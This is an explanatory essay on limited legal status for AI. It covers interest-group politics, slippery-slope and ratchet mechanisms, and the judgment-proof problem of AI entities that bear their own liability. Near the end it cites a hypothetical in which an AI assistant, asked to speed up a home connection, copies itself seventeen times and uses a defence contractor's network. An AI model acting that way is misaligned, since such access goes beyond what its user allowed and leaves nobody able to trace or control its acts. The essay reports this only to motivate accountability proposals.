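# Interest groups, public attachment and the expansion or repeal of AI legal status

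## What is limited legal status for AI, and who stands to gain or lose from it?

The debate over legal status for AI is about whether, and how far, the law should let software hold its own rights and duties. Anything that can hold rights and duties is a legal person. This includes human beings, companies, universities and most city governments, so calling something a legal person does not imply that it has a mind or soul. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most autonomous robots, and a large group of AI experts wrote to the Commission to object. The idea has since returned in a government bill in Argentina and, in the United States, mostly in bills to forbid it.

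Most proposals would give an AI system a limited legal status, with some parts of personhood but not others. For example, a legislature might let an AI system hold money and pay damages from it, but not vote. Whether the status would stay limited depends partly on politics. Developers might profit from it and ask for more. People who have grown attached to a chatbot might want protection for it, as might campaigners who think AI systems could suffer. Other people would want the status repealed. Who would prevail depends on what the legislature grants and who cares enough to fight over it.

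### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers tend to describe personhood as a bundle of separate rights, powers and duties, which they call incidents. In 2025 the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, drew up a short list of them, which Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) reproduces. A legal person can own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

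Suppose a baker turns her bakery into a company. The company owns the ovens and signs the lease. If a customer breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf, the customer sues the company. If the damages exceed the company's assets, the baker loses her investment but usually keeps her house. The company cannot vote, marry or go to prison. It has many of the legal rights and duties of a person but not all of them, and people generally accept this as normal.

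Legal personhood has no fixed minimum set of rights and duties. Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, counts as a legal person anything to which the law can ascribe even one right, duty or power. The Law Commission also accepts that different kinds of legal person can have different sets of rights and duties, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports. "Should AI be a person?" is therefore a poor question to put to a legislature, which would have to choose the particular rights, duties and powers an AI would have.

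For AI, the incidents that matter fall into three groups:

- Capacity to act is the power to change legal relations, by buying and selling, signing contracts or opening a bank account.
- Liability means that a court can order the AI system, or an entity identified with it, to pay for harm out of its own assets.
- Protection for its own sake consists of duties that other people owe to the AI system because of what might matter to it, such as a duty not to delete it or not to make it suffer.

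Existing law already separates legal capacity, liability and protection. A company has capacity and liability, but its shareholders can dissolve it and nobody thinks they have wronged it. Cruelty laws protect a dog, although it owns nothing and no one can sue it. Liability does depend on capacity in practice, because a judgment against something that owns nothing compensates nobody. A legislature that wants an AI entity to pay for harm therefore has to let it hold assets or make somebody insure it, but it could protect the entity for its own sake without doing either.

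Political rights, such as the vote, go beyond limited legal status. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) calls a company's legal status "thin" personhood and a citizen's "thick". Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes both kinds for AI. The paper counts free speech as part of thick personhood, although American courts protect a good deal of corporate speech. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2026) draws a related distinction between "fictional" persons, such as companies, and "non-fictional" ones, meaning individual human beings. A fictional person created for an AI system would have derogable entitlements, which the law may set aside. A legislature that creates a company-like status therefore keeps more freedom to reduce or repeal it than one that recognises a natural person.

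Argentina has the most concrete proposal. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to overhaul its companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could sign contracts and hold assets and would not need human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) notes that even the most autonomous format needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. In the Office of the President of Argentina's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei argues that people cheated by an AI-run firm are better off with a pool of assets to claim against than with none. His argument is about legal capacity and liability,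 and he does not suggest that society owes the AI anything. A Senate committee was still hearing experts for and against the bill on 19 August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

### Where the law stands now

In English law an AI system has no legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) starts from that premise and concludes that, for now, the legal problems concern the people and companies that use and rely on AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, took the same view in a July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, an AI system cannot itself be liable, and existing English law can generally allocate responsibility without a new regime. The Law Commission did not rule out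 personality for future systems. According to Legal Futures, it doubted that any present system was advanced enough to warrant personality, but expected the option to come up more often if the technology kept improving quickly.

American law reaches a similar position through a mix of court rulings and state laws. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, write that AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, but that it remains unsettled whether they are products, services, platforms or something else. Four states have pre-emptively banned AI personhood. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to name a machine as the author of a picture, which leaves the lower court's ruling against him in place (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim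 for artwork copyright*). Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI* notes that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent either.

Companies have already tried to use the idea as a defence. In a Canadian case, passenger Jake Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot had told him about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill to rule out such arguments, recounts the case. The bill is now law as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

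A robot cannot hold the title to a house, but a limited liability company can. Bayern argues that existing law lets software "inhabit" such a company through an operating agreement that commits the company to do what the software decides. If that is right, AI systems can have something close to legal capacity without a new statute. Alexander and Caviola observe that the state bans do not settle whether a non-person may run a corporation.

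### Why a small group can beat a large one

Public choice studies politics on the assumption that voters, officials and lobbies respond to incentives much as people in markets do. One of its central arguments, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it. A favourable law benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped to get it, so each member does best by letting the others do the work. This matters less in a small group with large stakes, because one member's share of the benefit may exceed the cost of the entire campaign, but it can stop a large group with small stakes from campaigning at all.

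In an invented example, five AI firms would each gain $200 million from a rule that limits what they owe when their systems cause harm. The rule would cost 130 million households $12 each in losses that are no longer compensated. The firms would gain $1 billion in total and the households would lose $1.56 billion, leaving the country $560 million worse off.

A firm that spends $10 million lobbying for the rule breaks even if the money raises the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points. It will probably spend the money, and will hire people who know which committee matters. A household would save only $12 even if it could stop the rule alone. Its letter might change the odds by one in a million, which makes the letter worth about a thousandth of a cent. Most households will therefore, quite reasonably, never learn that the rule exists. If each gave a dollar, they would have $130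 million to oppose the rule, but they don't raise it because each household would save the same $12 whether or not it gave.

Harm from AI would not fall evenly on households, as an equal loss of $12 each would suggest. The same $1.56 billion could be the total lost by 13,000 people who each go without $120,000 in compensation. Those people would have strong reason to organise, but nobody knows who they will be before the harm happens. Their future lawyers have a steadier interest because they know in advance that they stand to lose fees. If lawyers took a third of each award, which is common in American injury cases, the rule would cost the profession $520 million.

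Olson explained why large groups do sometimes organise. Some organisations offer their members something that outsiders cannot get, such as a union's help in a dispute or a professional body's training and insurance. Members join for these services, and the lobbying is a by-product. People who might lose from a new legal status for AI therefore do not have to build an organisation from nothing if an existing one takes up their cause.

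In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to distinguish four cases, according to whether people see the benefits and costs of a measure as falling on a few or on many. The AI measures in the last column are illustrations.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | An AI measure that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Client politics | A limit on what developers owe when an AI entity causes harm |
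| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial politics | A rule that developers answer in full for such harm |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | A duty on AI entities to buy insurance, with insurers on one side and developers on the other |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A ban on AI personhood before any AI system has it |

The five-firm example is a case of client politics, which favours quiet deals. Entrepreneurial politics is named for the person who takes up the cause of a scattered public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Which category a measure falls into depends on how people see it, so one widely reported accident can move a liability rule from client politics into a public fight.

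A law that protects AI systems for their own sake fits the table badly. The main beneficiary would be the AI system, which cannot vote or join an organization, while the costs would fall on the few firms that would have to keep old models running or change how they train new ones. On Olson's reasoning alone, such a law should almost never pass. It would need people who care enough about AI systems to campaign on their behalf.

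### The groups and their stakes

- Developers gain if an AI entity absorbs liability that would otherwise reach them, a manoeuvre that Brakel compares to setting up a foreign subsidiary and letting it fail, and they lose if the status brings duties towards the AI itself.
- Attached users want a particular system to go on existing unchanged, as the "Save 4o" campaigners did in early 2026 when OpenAI replaced its 4o model.
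- AI rights advocates, such as the Sentience Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights, want the law to take account of the interests AI systems may have.
- Insurers would collect premiums if AI entities had to carry cover, and would pay the claims, so they have a stake in how a statute defines and caps the harm.
- Injured people need a defendant with money, and their lawyers earn fees only when there is one.
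- Workers may lose jobs or bargaining power to AI-run firms, and they too want an employer they can hold to account when an automated system injures someone.
- Religious groups have a doctrine to defend: Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, traces American personhood rights to beliefs about the created nature of human beings.
- Child-safety groups want companies to remain answerable for what chatbots do to minors.
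- Officials can win investment or votes, and the two may pull apart, with Argentina's government courting AI ventures while several American state legislators campaign against AI personhood.

Only some of these stakes are financial, such as the value of a liability cap to a developer. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, or a believer who thinks personhood belongs only to human beings, has a stake that is hard to express in money, and may work harder to protect it than one would expect from the money involved.

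### Ideas and voters

Critics of public choice have long objected that it leaves out conviction and elections. They point out that people campaign for causes that earn them nothing, and that politicians fear voters as well as lobbies. Wilson, one of these critics, thought self-interest could not explain the entrepreneurial cases. Olson thought the theory fitted economic groups better than religious or philanthropic ones, which makes it harder to apply to AI legal status, where advocates and churches are among the main parties.

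In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But answering a poll takes little effort, so legislators cannot tell from this result how many voters would change their vote over the issue or notice a liability cap deep in a commercial bill.

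The California bill gives some idea of how interests and opinion combine in practice. The Senate committee's analysis lists nineteen supporters, including the two child-safety organisations that sponsored the bill, nine union bodies, the state's consumer attorneys and several consumer and privacy groups. Only two organisations opposed it, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade association TechNet. Almost none of the nineteen existed to work on AI liability, so this looks like an example of Olson's by-product theory, in which organisations that people joined for other reasons also support the interests of a scattered public. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to none.

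The firms did, however, get some of what they wanted. Their trade bodies had complained that the bill might stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation and foreseeability. A week before the final vote, the Senate amended the text to clarify which defences and evidence remained open, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), and the enacted section expressly preserves evidence on both points. The defence that the bill abolished was also of doubtful value, since committee staff knew of no defendant who had ever won with it. A bill that threatened five firms with the loss of $200 million each would be a much harder test of the influence of voters and child-safety groups.

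## How can a first grant of legal status change later political choices?

A legislature that gives AI systems a limited legal status changes the politics of later votes on a wider one. By then, an industry may depend on the limited status, and voters may be used to it. Someone who doesn't want AI to have full personhood may therefore oppose a limited law that they would otherwise accept.

The claim that giving AI a company-like legal status could lead to full personhood is a slippery slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh calls the first decision A and the later one B, and counts as a slippery slope any case in which A materially raises the chance that others will bring about B. A does not have to resemble B or make it inevitable. Slippery slope arguments have a poor reputation, and the usual reply is that lawmakers who can tell the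 two statuses apart today will still be able to do so in ten years. Volokh answered that being able to draw a line between two laws matters little if other people will not draw it there.

Volokh argues that passing one law, A, can make a further law, B, more likely, because voters have little time and rely on rules of thumb, and because a new law can change who has money and whom legislators listen to. He grants that such slippery slopes would be rare if voters had settled views and unlimited time to study every proposal, since most people who disliked B before A passed would still dislike it afterwards. His examples come mostly from guns, privacy and free speech, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Suppose A lets an AI entity own property, make contracts and pay damages out of its own assets, and B grants full personhood, which would add protection for the AI system's own sake and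 perhaps political rights.

### An industry with something to defend

If Congress legalised the sale of marijuana but banned advertisements for it, a multi-billion-dollar industry would begin to operate openly. If the companies found that advertising was profitable, they would probably lobby to lift the ban, give money to friendly candidates and organise their customers, and legislators from the states that grow the crop would listen. Volokh calls this a political power slippery slope, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind about marijuana.

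A law can also change the political balance by making a group larger or smaller. Volokh imagines a public in which half the people own guns and half don't. A handgun ban is opposed by 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners, so it loses by 52.5% to 47.5%. The legislature then requires costly safety training for new buyers, fewer people take up guns, and owners eventually shrink to 40% of the public. Opinion within each group stays the same, but the ban now wins by 53% to 47%.

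If AI had a limited legal status, the firms that built AI entities, the insurers that covered them, the lawyers who set them up and the officials who kept the register would all have a reason to want more AI entities with wider powers. It is less clear that they would want full personhood, since a developer gains nothing from a duty to keep an old model running, unlike the marijuana seller, who gains from advertising. These groups would therefore probably push for more legal capacity well before they pushed for any protection.

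The entities might also have money of their own to spend on politics. Massachusetts once banned companies from campaigning on certain ballot measures, and Volokh thinks the ban was probably meant to make it easier to impose a corporate income tax. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1978. Nobody knows whether a company run by software could claim the same protection. If it could, a legislature that created such companies might be unable to keep their money out of the debate about their status.

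### What people infer from the law

Most people have no considered opinion on most legal questions, so they sensibly treat existing law as a clue to what the law should be. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows only that peyote is illegal and concludes that it is probably dangerous, because Congress presumably consulted experts. He calls this the is-ought heuristic, and he calls a slippery slope that depends on it "attitude-altering."

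His main example concerns surveillance. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered tracking internet use after the September 2001 attacks, most people on both sides accepted the telephone rule without asking whether it was right, and argued about whether a web page was like a phone number.

Volokh also cites a survey by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza that comes close to testing this directly. Support for racial preferences in federal contracting was 43%, and it rose to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. That is a large increase, but the survey recorded people's immediate answers, and the change may not have lasted.

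A voter who has never thought about AI legal status might similarly learn that an AI system can own a house and be sued in its own name, and infer that it is the sort of thing that can have rights. Volokh expects such effects to be strongest where a question looks complicated, as this one does, where few people feel strongly about it and where the public trusts the institution that decided it. But someone who believes on religious grounds that only human beings can be persons is unlikely to take a companies act as evidence to the contrary. Volokh also thinks that people learn less from laws they regard as special-interest deals, so a status that developers had visibly written for their own benefit might change few minds. Companies have also been legal persons for centuries, yet few people have concluded that it is wrong to dissolve one.

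Judges draw inferences from statutes too. In 1970, no statute settled whether maritime law allowed a claim for wrongful death. The Supreme Court allowed the claim, partly because Congress and every state had passed laws permitting such claims in other settings. A court deciding whether an AI entity could inherit money might reason the same way from a statute that mentioned only contracts and damages.

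A limited law may also change which proposals look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and half preferred the mid-priced model. When the researchers added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a right not to be deleted is an extreme proposal before any AI system has legal status, but it might look like a compromise once AI entities can own property and the most radical campaigners are asking for votes for AI.

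### Small amendments and apparent winners

Volokh's example of small-change tolerance is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, so few object, and those who do risk looking like fanatics. Newspapers also seldom cover the sixth step in a series. A committed group with respectable backing can therefore achieve a large change through a series of small requests.

A later government could gradually remove the human safeguards in Argentina's companies bill. Few voters would notice if it dropped the requirement for a human legal representative through one clause in a commercial statute, then capped the human promoter's liability through another a few years later.

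Small steps can also backfire, as Volokh acknowledges. If some people oppose every tax rise, however small, a government that wants to raise a tax from 20% to 40% may do better with one big fight than with ten fights over two percentage points each. Similarly, people who think any legal personhood for a machine is wrong in principle would fight every step toward AI status.

Political momentum depends on how strong legislators think a lobby is. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Congressman Charles Schumer said the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. The vote had not reduced the association's membership, but legislators can only guess how many votes a lobby controls, and a defeat gives them a reason to guess lower. If a limited status for AI passed over the objections of churches and unions, legislators might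 worry less about those groups when the next bill came up. Momentum can also favour opponents of AI status. After the California Assembly voted unanimously for its AI liability bill, legislators in other states may conclude that they too can safely defy the technology industry.

Winning can weaken a movement as well. Donations to American anti-alcohol groups fell sharply once Prohibition was in force, because supporters thought their work was done. Campaigners who won a limited legal status for AI might also stop organizing, while their opponents started raising money.

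Volokh thought the most plausible route from gun registration to confiscation was practical. Once guns are registered, the government knows where they are, which makes confiscation easier to carry out and searches easier to justify in court. A limited legal status for AI would similarly require ways to establish the identity of each system, where to send its court papers and who can sign for its bank account. These unanswered questions are currently serious practical objections to full personhood, and the limited law would have dealt with them.

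A hypothetical legislature of 100 members shows how these effects could add up. Forty members support full personhood. They also support the limited law, as do 15 others who want nothing beyond it, so the limited law passes by 55 votes to 45. Over the next ten years, an industry grows up around AI entities and wins over six members whose districts include its employees. Another six get used to AI entities and come to think full personhood is reasonable. Full personhood now has 52 votes and passes.

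The industry or the change in attitudes alone would have brought the total only to 46, short of a majority. Adding the two effects together also assumes that they sway different members. If two members appear in both groups of six, the total is 50, which is still not a majority. The two effects may also interfere with each other, because heavy lobbying makes a law look like a special-interest deal.

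### Why repeal can hurt people who gained nothing

A legal status is a ratchet if it is easier to extend than to withdraw. Volokh's mechanisms mainly concern extension. The economist Gordon Tullock explained why a privilege can be so hard to withdraw, even when it no longer seems to benefit its holders much.

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) observed that many government programmes meant to help an industry do not seem to be succeeding. He argued that the people in the industry at the start made a gain, but the price of entry then rose until newcomers did no better than they would have done elsewhere. Ending the programme would still cause those newcomers large losses.

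Suppose that a state issues 100 free licences for AI entities, and each saves its holder $2 million a year in liability costs. An investor who wants a 10% return will pay $20 million for one. If the legislature later abolishes the status, the buyer loses the whole $20 million, while the original holder, who has already sold, loses nothing. The buyer will therefore fight hard to keep the status, even though it earns them no more than another investment of similar risk would.

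The standard example is New York's taxi medallions, transferable permits to run a cab. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, their price rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, and one sold for $1.26 million. The economist John Kay (2004) argued in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that the city could no longer deregulate because doing so would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. Phasing the system out would not help much either, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin found a partial answer by giving new licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

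A privilege that the trap protects from repeal can still lose its value to competition. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber later brought the medallion market close to collapse, and lenders foreclosed on many medallion loans, according to the teaching site Living Economics. This happened without New York abolishing any medallions. An AI licence could similarly lose its value if insurance became so cheap that ordinary companies could run the same systems at no greater risk.

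How far the trap applies to AI depends on how scarce the legal status is. A medallion was worth a million dollars because the city issued so few. If anyone could register an AI entity for a $200 fee, nobody would pay $20 million for one, and competition would lead firms to pass most of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Repeal would still hurt firms that had signed contracts and designed products around the status, and shareholders who had paid more for their shares because they expected the status to bring benefits. But these losses would be smaller and more scattered than those of medallion owners, and a legislature could reduce them further by giving several years' notice.

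Tullock's later article, *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), considers what would happen if a state closed its university. The current students would lose, but the graduates would slowly gain as degrees became rarer. Tullock thought the case nearly unique, but a legislature could do something similar by ending the registration of new AI entities and letting existing ones keep their status. The existing holders might even support this freeze, since it would protect them from new rivals. So if lawmakers turned against AI status, they might find it much easier to close it to newcomers than to abolish it.

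### Laws that create supporters, and laws that lose them

Political scientists who study how laws create supporters call this process policy feedback. The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." Theda Skocpol, in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), traced it in the pensions the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. As the pensions grew, more veterans joined their main organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for larger pensions. The office that paid the pensions became one of the biggest in the federal government and had its own interest in expansion.

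People also arrange their lives around a law. Paul Pierson argued in 1993 that such commitments can lock a policy in, because changing course becomes harder as more people plan on the policy continuing. For example, workers may have paid into a state pension for 30 years. An AI entity with long leases and thousands of customers might create similar commitments, since abolishing it suddenly would leave the people it deals with unsure who owed them what.

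But not every programme builds a constituency. Social Security, the American state pension, serves a large group of older people who vote and whom politicians like to be seen helping. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families, had politically weak recipients, and Congress ended it in 1996. AI systems would be weaker still, because they have no vote. Medicaid, the health programme for Americans on low incomes, may be a closer comparison. Its patients have little political power, but it has lasted partly because state governors defend it. The human allies of an AI legal status, however, would tend to defend the parts that benefited them.

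A law can also lose its original supporters. European subsidies for biofuels at first united farmers, manufacturers and environmentalists. As the effects of biofuels on land use and food prices became clearer, some of the coalition turned against them, and the European Union cut its support without ending it. Even the Civil War pensions became so entangled with party patronage that they weakened the case for a general old-age pension. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler's study of public opinion on the 2010 American health reform, argues that feedback does not always occur and that other forces may offset it. For AI, the obvious danger is that an entity injures many people and has almost no assets to compensate them. That could turn the public against the status before it had gained many supporters.

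### When fear of full personhood blocks the limited law

The invented legislature passed the limited law because 15 members wanted it and did not think about what might follow. Suppose instead that they realize the limited law could raise support for full personhood from 40 votes to 52, and that they would rather have no AI status at all than risk that. All 15 vote against the limited law. It fails with 40 votes out of 100, although 55 members think it would be a good law. Five defections would have been enough to deny it a majority.

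Volokh calls it a slippery slope inefficiency when a measure that most people favour on its merits fails because some of them fear what others will do with it later. The measure can fail even if that fear is mistaken, as long as the people in the middle believe it.

Those members can have reason to vote no even if they think full personhood is unlikely. One of the 15 might expect the limited law to do one unit of good and full personhood to do five units of harm. She should vote no if she thinks the limited law raises the chance of full personhood by more than 20 percentage points, because a 20-point increase in the chance of five units of harm cancels one unit of good. If she thinks full personhood would do 50 units of harm, an increase of more than two points is enough. This is one reason why people who regard AI personhood as a catastrophe may reasonably refuse even modest proposals.

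A legislator who cannot estimate these probabilities may look at who supports the bill. Volokh calls this the ad hominem heuristic, and he thinks it often makes sense, even though it coarsens debate. If a group that openly wants full personhood campaigns for the limited law, the 15 have a reason to suspect that the group sees the law as a first step. AI rights advocates could therefore reduce support for a liability bill by endorsing it.

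Supporters of a limited law could try to reassure the 15 by ruling out full personhood. Volokh points out that a constitutional right to own guns would make some people more willing to accept gun registration, because they would no longer fear confiscation. A constitutional clause that reserved natural personhood for human beings might likewise make some people more willing to accept a company-like status for AI. The same words in an ordinary statute would reassure people less, since a later majority could repeal it.

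Volokh also suggests bills that give both sides something, so that neither looks like the winner or gains momentum. A legislature could grant AI entities legal capacity but make developers liable for any damages the entities could not pay. That would also reduce the industry's gain from legal status, and so perhaps the size of the lobby that grew up around it. But developers might then lose interest in the limited law.

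### Telling a ratchet from a common cause

If a state passes the limited law and adopts full personhood eight years later, the limited law may have contributed to the change. But AI systems may also have become so much more capable, or so much better liked, that the state would have adopted full personhood anyway. The same question arises whenever one reform follows another, as when same-sex marriage followed civil unions. Volokh wanted to include case studies in his article but left them out because it is so hard to tell whether the first reform caused the second.

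Road spending shows why it is hard to tell whether a law changed later policy. A country with a powerful trucking lobby might reserve its fuel tax for roads and then spend more on roads than its neighbour. The reserved tax may have protected the spending, or the truckers may have been strong enough to get the money without it.

The best evidence would come from places where a law granting AI limited status passed or failed almost by chance, such as by a single vote or because of a governor's unexpected veto. Imagine that support for full personhood rises from 40% to 52% in states where the law narrowly passed, and from 40% to 49% in similar states where it narrowly failed. The law would then account for about three of the 12 points, and something that affected all the states would account for the other nine. Random assignment would provide even better evidence. When Mexico introduced a cash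 benefit for poor families, it chose at random which villages would get it first, and the political scientist Ana De La O found that turnout was higher in those villages. Legislatures are unlikely to grant AI status by lottery, but survey researchers can tell a random half of their respondents that such a law exists and compare the two groups' answers.

The details of a campaign would also help identify the cause. If an industry created by the limited law is responsible, much of the money for the wider campaign should come from firms that did not exist before that law. If the money comes from advocates who were already campaigning, the limited law may have made little difference. If the law changed attitudes, the change should be largest among people who know about it and had no firm view beforehand. Momentum should appear within months, before any industry has had time to grow. If support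 for full personhood was rising just as fast before the limited law passed, a common cause is the more likely explanation.

Attempts at repeal would be the most direct test of whether a first grant of legal status acts as a ratchet. If the law depends only on public enthusiasm for AI, then once that enthusiasm fades, legislatures should withdraw a status about as readily as they granted it. If the status survives a turn in public opinion because its holders defend it, that is much better evidence of a ratchet than any number of expansions.

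Counting cases can also mislead because slippery slope warnings affect which legislatures pass a limited law. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, distinguish a slippery slope argument from a slippery slope event, and note that a persuasive argument can prevent the event. Legislatures that believe a limited law will lead to full AI personhood will reject it, and nobody will find out whether they were right. Those that pass it will tend to be the ones whose members feared full personhood least, in some cases because they favored it. If most of them went on to extend the status, that would be weak evidence that a more reluctant legislature would do the same.

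## When does a developer gain from an AI entity that bears its own liability?

An industry will form to defend a first grant of legal status only if the status is worth money to somebody. The obvious candidate is the developer, which might save a lot by moving liability onto an AI entity that cannot pay. The savings would depend on the size of the harm, the entity's assets and whom else the victims can sue.

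### The judgment-proof problem

People and companies are judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns $20,000 can lose no more than that, so an accident that does $1 million of harm costs them the same as one that does $20,000. They tend to take too little care and to do risky things too often. They also have little reason to insure, because much of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

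In an invented case, a developer's AI system schedules deliveries for chemical plants and has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm, an expected cost of $5 million a year. If victims can sue the developer and it can pay, the developer bears that cost. If a statute instead makes the system a separate entity with $20 million of its own and lets victims sue only that entity, the entity can pay at most $20 million. Its expected payment is then $0.2 million a year, and the victims bear the other $4.8 million.

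The expected cost that shifts to victims each year is p × (H − A), where p is the chance of an accident that year, H is the harm and A is the value of what the entity owns. The developer gains from rare disasters, in which H exceeds A. If A is at least as large as H, no cost shifts to victims. For example, an entity with $20 million that gives airline passengers bad advice about fares can pay for its mistakes in full, so its developer gains nothing at the passengers' expense.

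The entity also changes the developer's behaviour. Suppose that $1 million a year of extra testing would halve the risk. A developer liable for all damages would save $2.5 million in expected damages, so it would pay for the tests. A developer shielded by the entity would save only $0.1 million, so it wouldn't. If the system earns $3 million a year before damages, a fully liable developer would lose money even with the tests and would shut the system down. A shielded developer would make $2.8 million a year and keep the system running.

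Large developers would get most of the benefit from an AI entity because they have more money to lose. A start-up with $60 million cannot pay more than $60 million, so its expected payment without an entity is $0.6 million a year, and an entity would save it only $0.4 million of that. A company worth hundreds of billions would save the full $4.8 million a year. Start-ups may still be more persuasive witnesses at a committee hearing.

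A large company can already put a risky business into a subsidiary with $20 million, but victims can still sue the parent for its own carelessness in building the system or for selling a defective product. An AI entity would therefore give a developer little more protection than an ordinary subsidiary does, unless the statute also barred those claims.

The $5 million figure also depends on the developer paying for all the harm its system does. In much of injury law, a company pays only if it was careless or its product was defective. A developer that has run every reasonable test may then owe nothing and have no liability to move, although it might still want the entity in case a jury disagrees about what was reasonable. This kind of rule does not make a thinly funded entity careful, though, because the entity can still save money by being careless. For example, reasonable care might cost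 $1 million a year while carelessness risks only $0.2 million in expected damages.

The entity exposes some people to more risk than others. A bank can refuse to lend to it without a guarantee from the developer, and a supplier can ask for payment in advance, but a family living beside the chemical plant can't protect itself in either way.

### How insurance or developer liability removes the gain

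A legislature could require the entity to carry $500 million of insurance. An insurer would charge at least $5 million a year, plus its own costs, which would have to be paid from the system's earnings. Alternatively, the law could let victims collect the first $20 million from the entity and the rest from the developer. The expected payments would be $0.2 million for the entity and $4.8 million for the developer, which add up to the original $5 million.

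| Who pays for the harm | Expected yearly cost to the developer's side | Expected yearly loss left with victims | Yearly saving if testing halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | $5 million | None | $2.5 million |
| Only an entity with $20 million | $0.2 million | $4.8 million | $0.1 million |
| The entity, with $100 million of insurance | $1.2 million | $3.8 million | $0.6 million |
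| The entity, with $500 million of insurance | $5 million | None | $2.5 million |
| The entity first, then the developer | $5 million | None | $2.5 million |

The table leaves out insurers' costs and assumes that insurers charge a lower premium to a customer that tests. With $100 million of cover, the $1 million of testing still costs more than it saves. A legislature could therefore require a respectable-sounding amount of insurance and leave most of the problem unsolved.

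Shavell pointed out that insurance also works badly if the insurer cannot tell a careful customer from a careless one. An entity that once risked its own $20 million may now risk nothing, and so will be less careful. This is a serious problem for AI because insurers have few past disasters from which to set a price. Requiring the entity to hold $500 million in cash would avoid the problem but cost far more. If tying up money costs the developer 5% a year, it would pay $25 million a year to cover an expected harm of $5 million.

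A developer that loses interest in the entity when it must insure in full or stand behind the entity's debts probably wanted the $4.8 million. One that still wants the entity on those terms presumably values something else, such as letting an AI system sign contracts without a human.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. The paper starts from a different problem, which is how to tell AI systems apart. In its hypothetical example, a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of the systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the network or on whose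 behalf.

An A-corp would be a legal entity owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once publicly recorded.

The owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the key as an act of the A-corp. The A-corp could not escape a claim by blaming a rogue assistant, because the assistant would have no separate legal existence. Investigators could trace any act through the chain of permissions to the A-corp and its owners.

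An A-corp that caused harm would pay out of its own assets. Arbel and colleagues think this would influence the AI manager as well as the owners. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so one that risks losing them has a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. But the judgment-proof problem applies to the manager too. If its A-corp has $20 million, the manager loses no more from a $500 million disaster than from a $20 million one.

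An A-corp's owners would generally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm that no human could practicably have prevented would deter nobody and might seem unfair. They also want people to choose A-corps over releasing anonymous agents, and limited liability would encourage that. They think it may eventually be prudent to require A-corps for capable agents.

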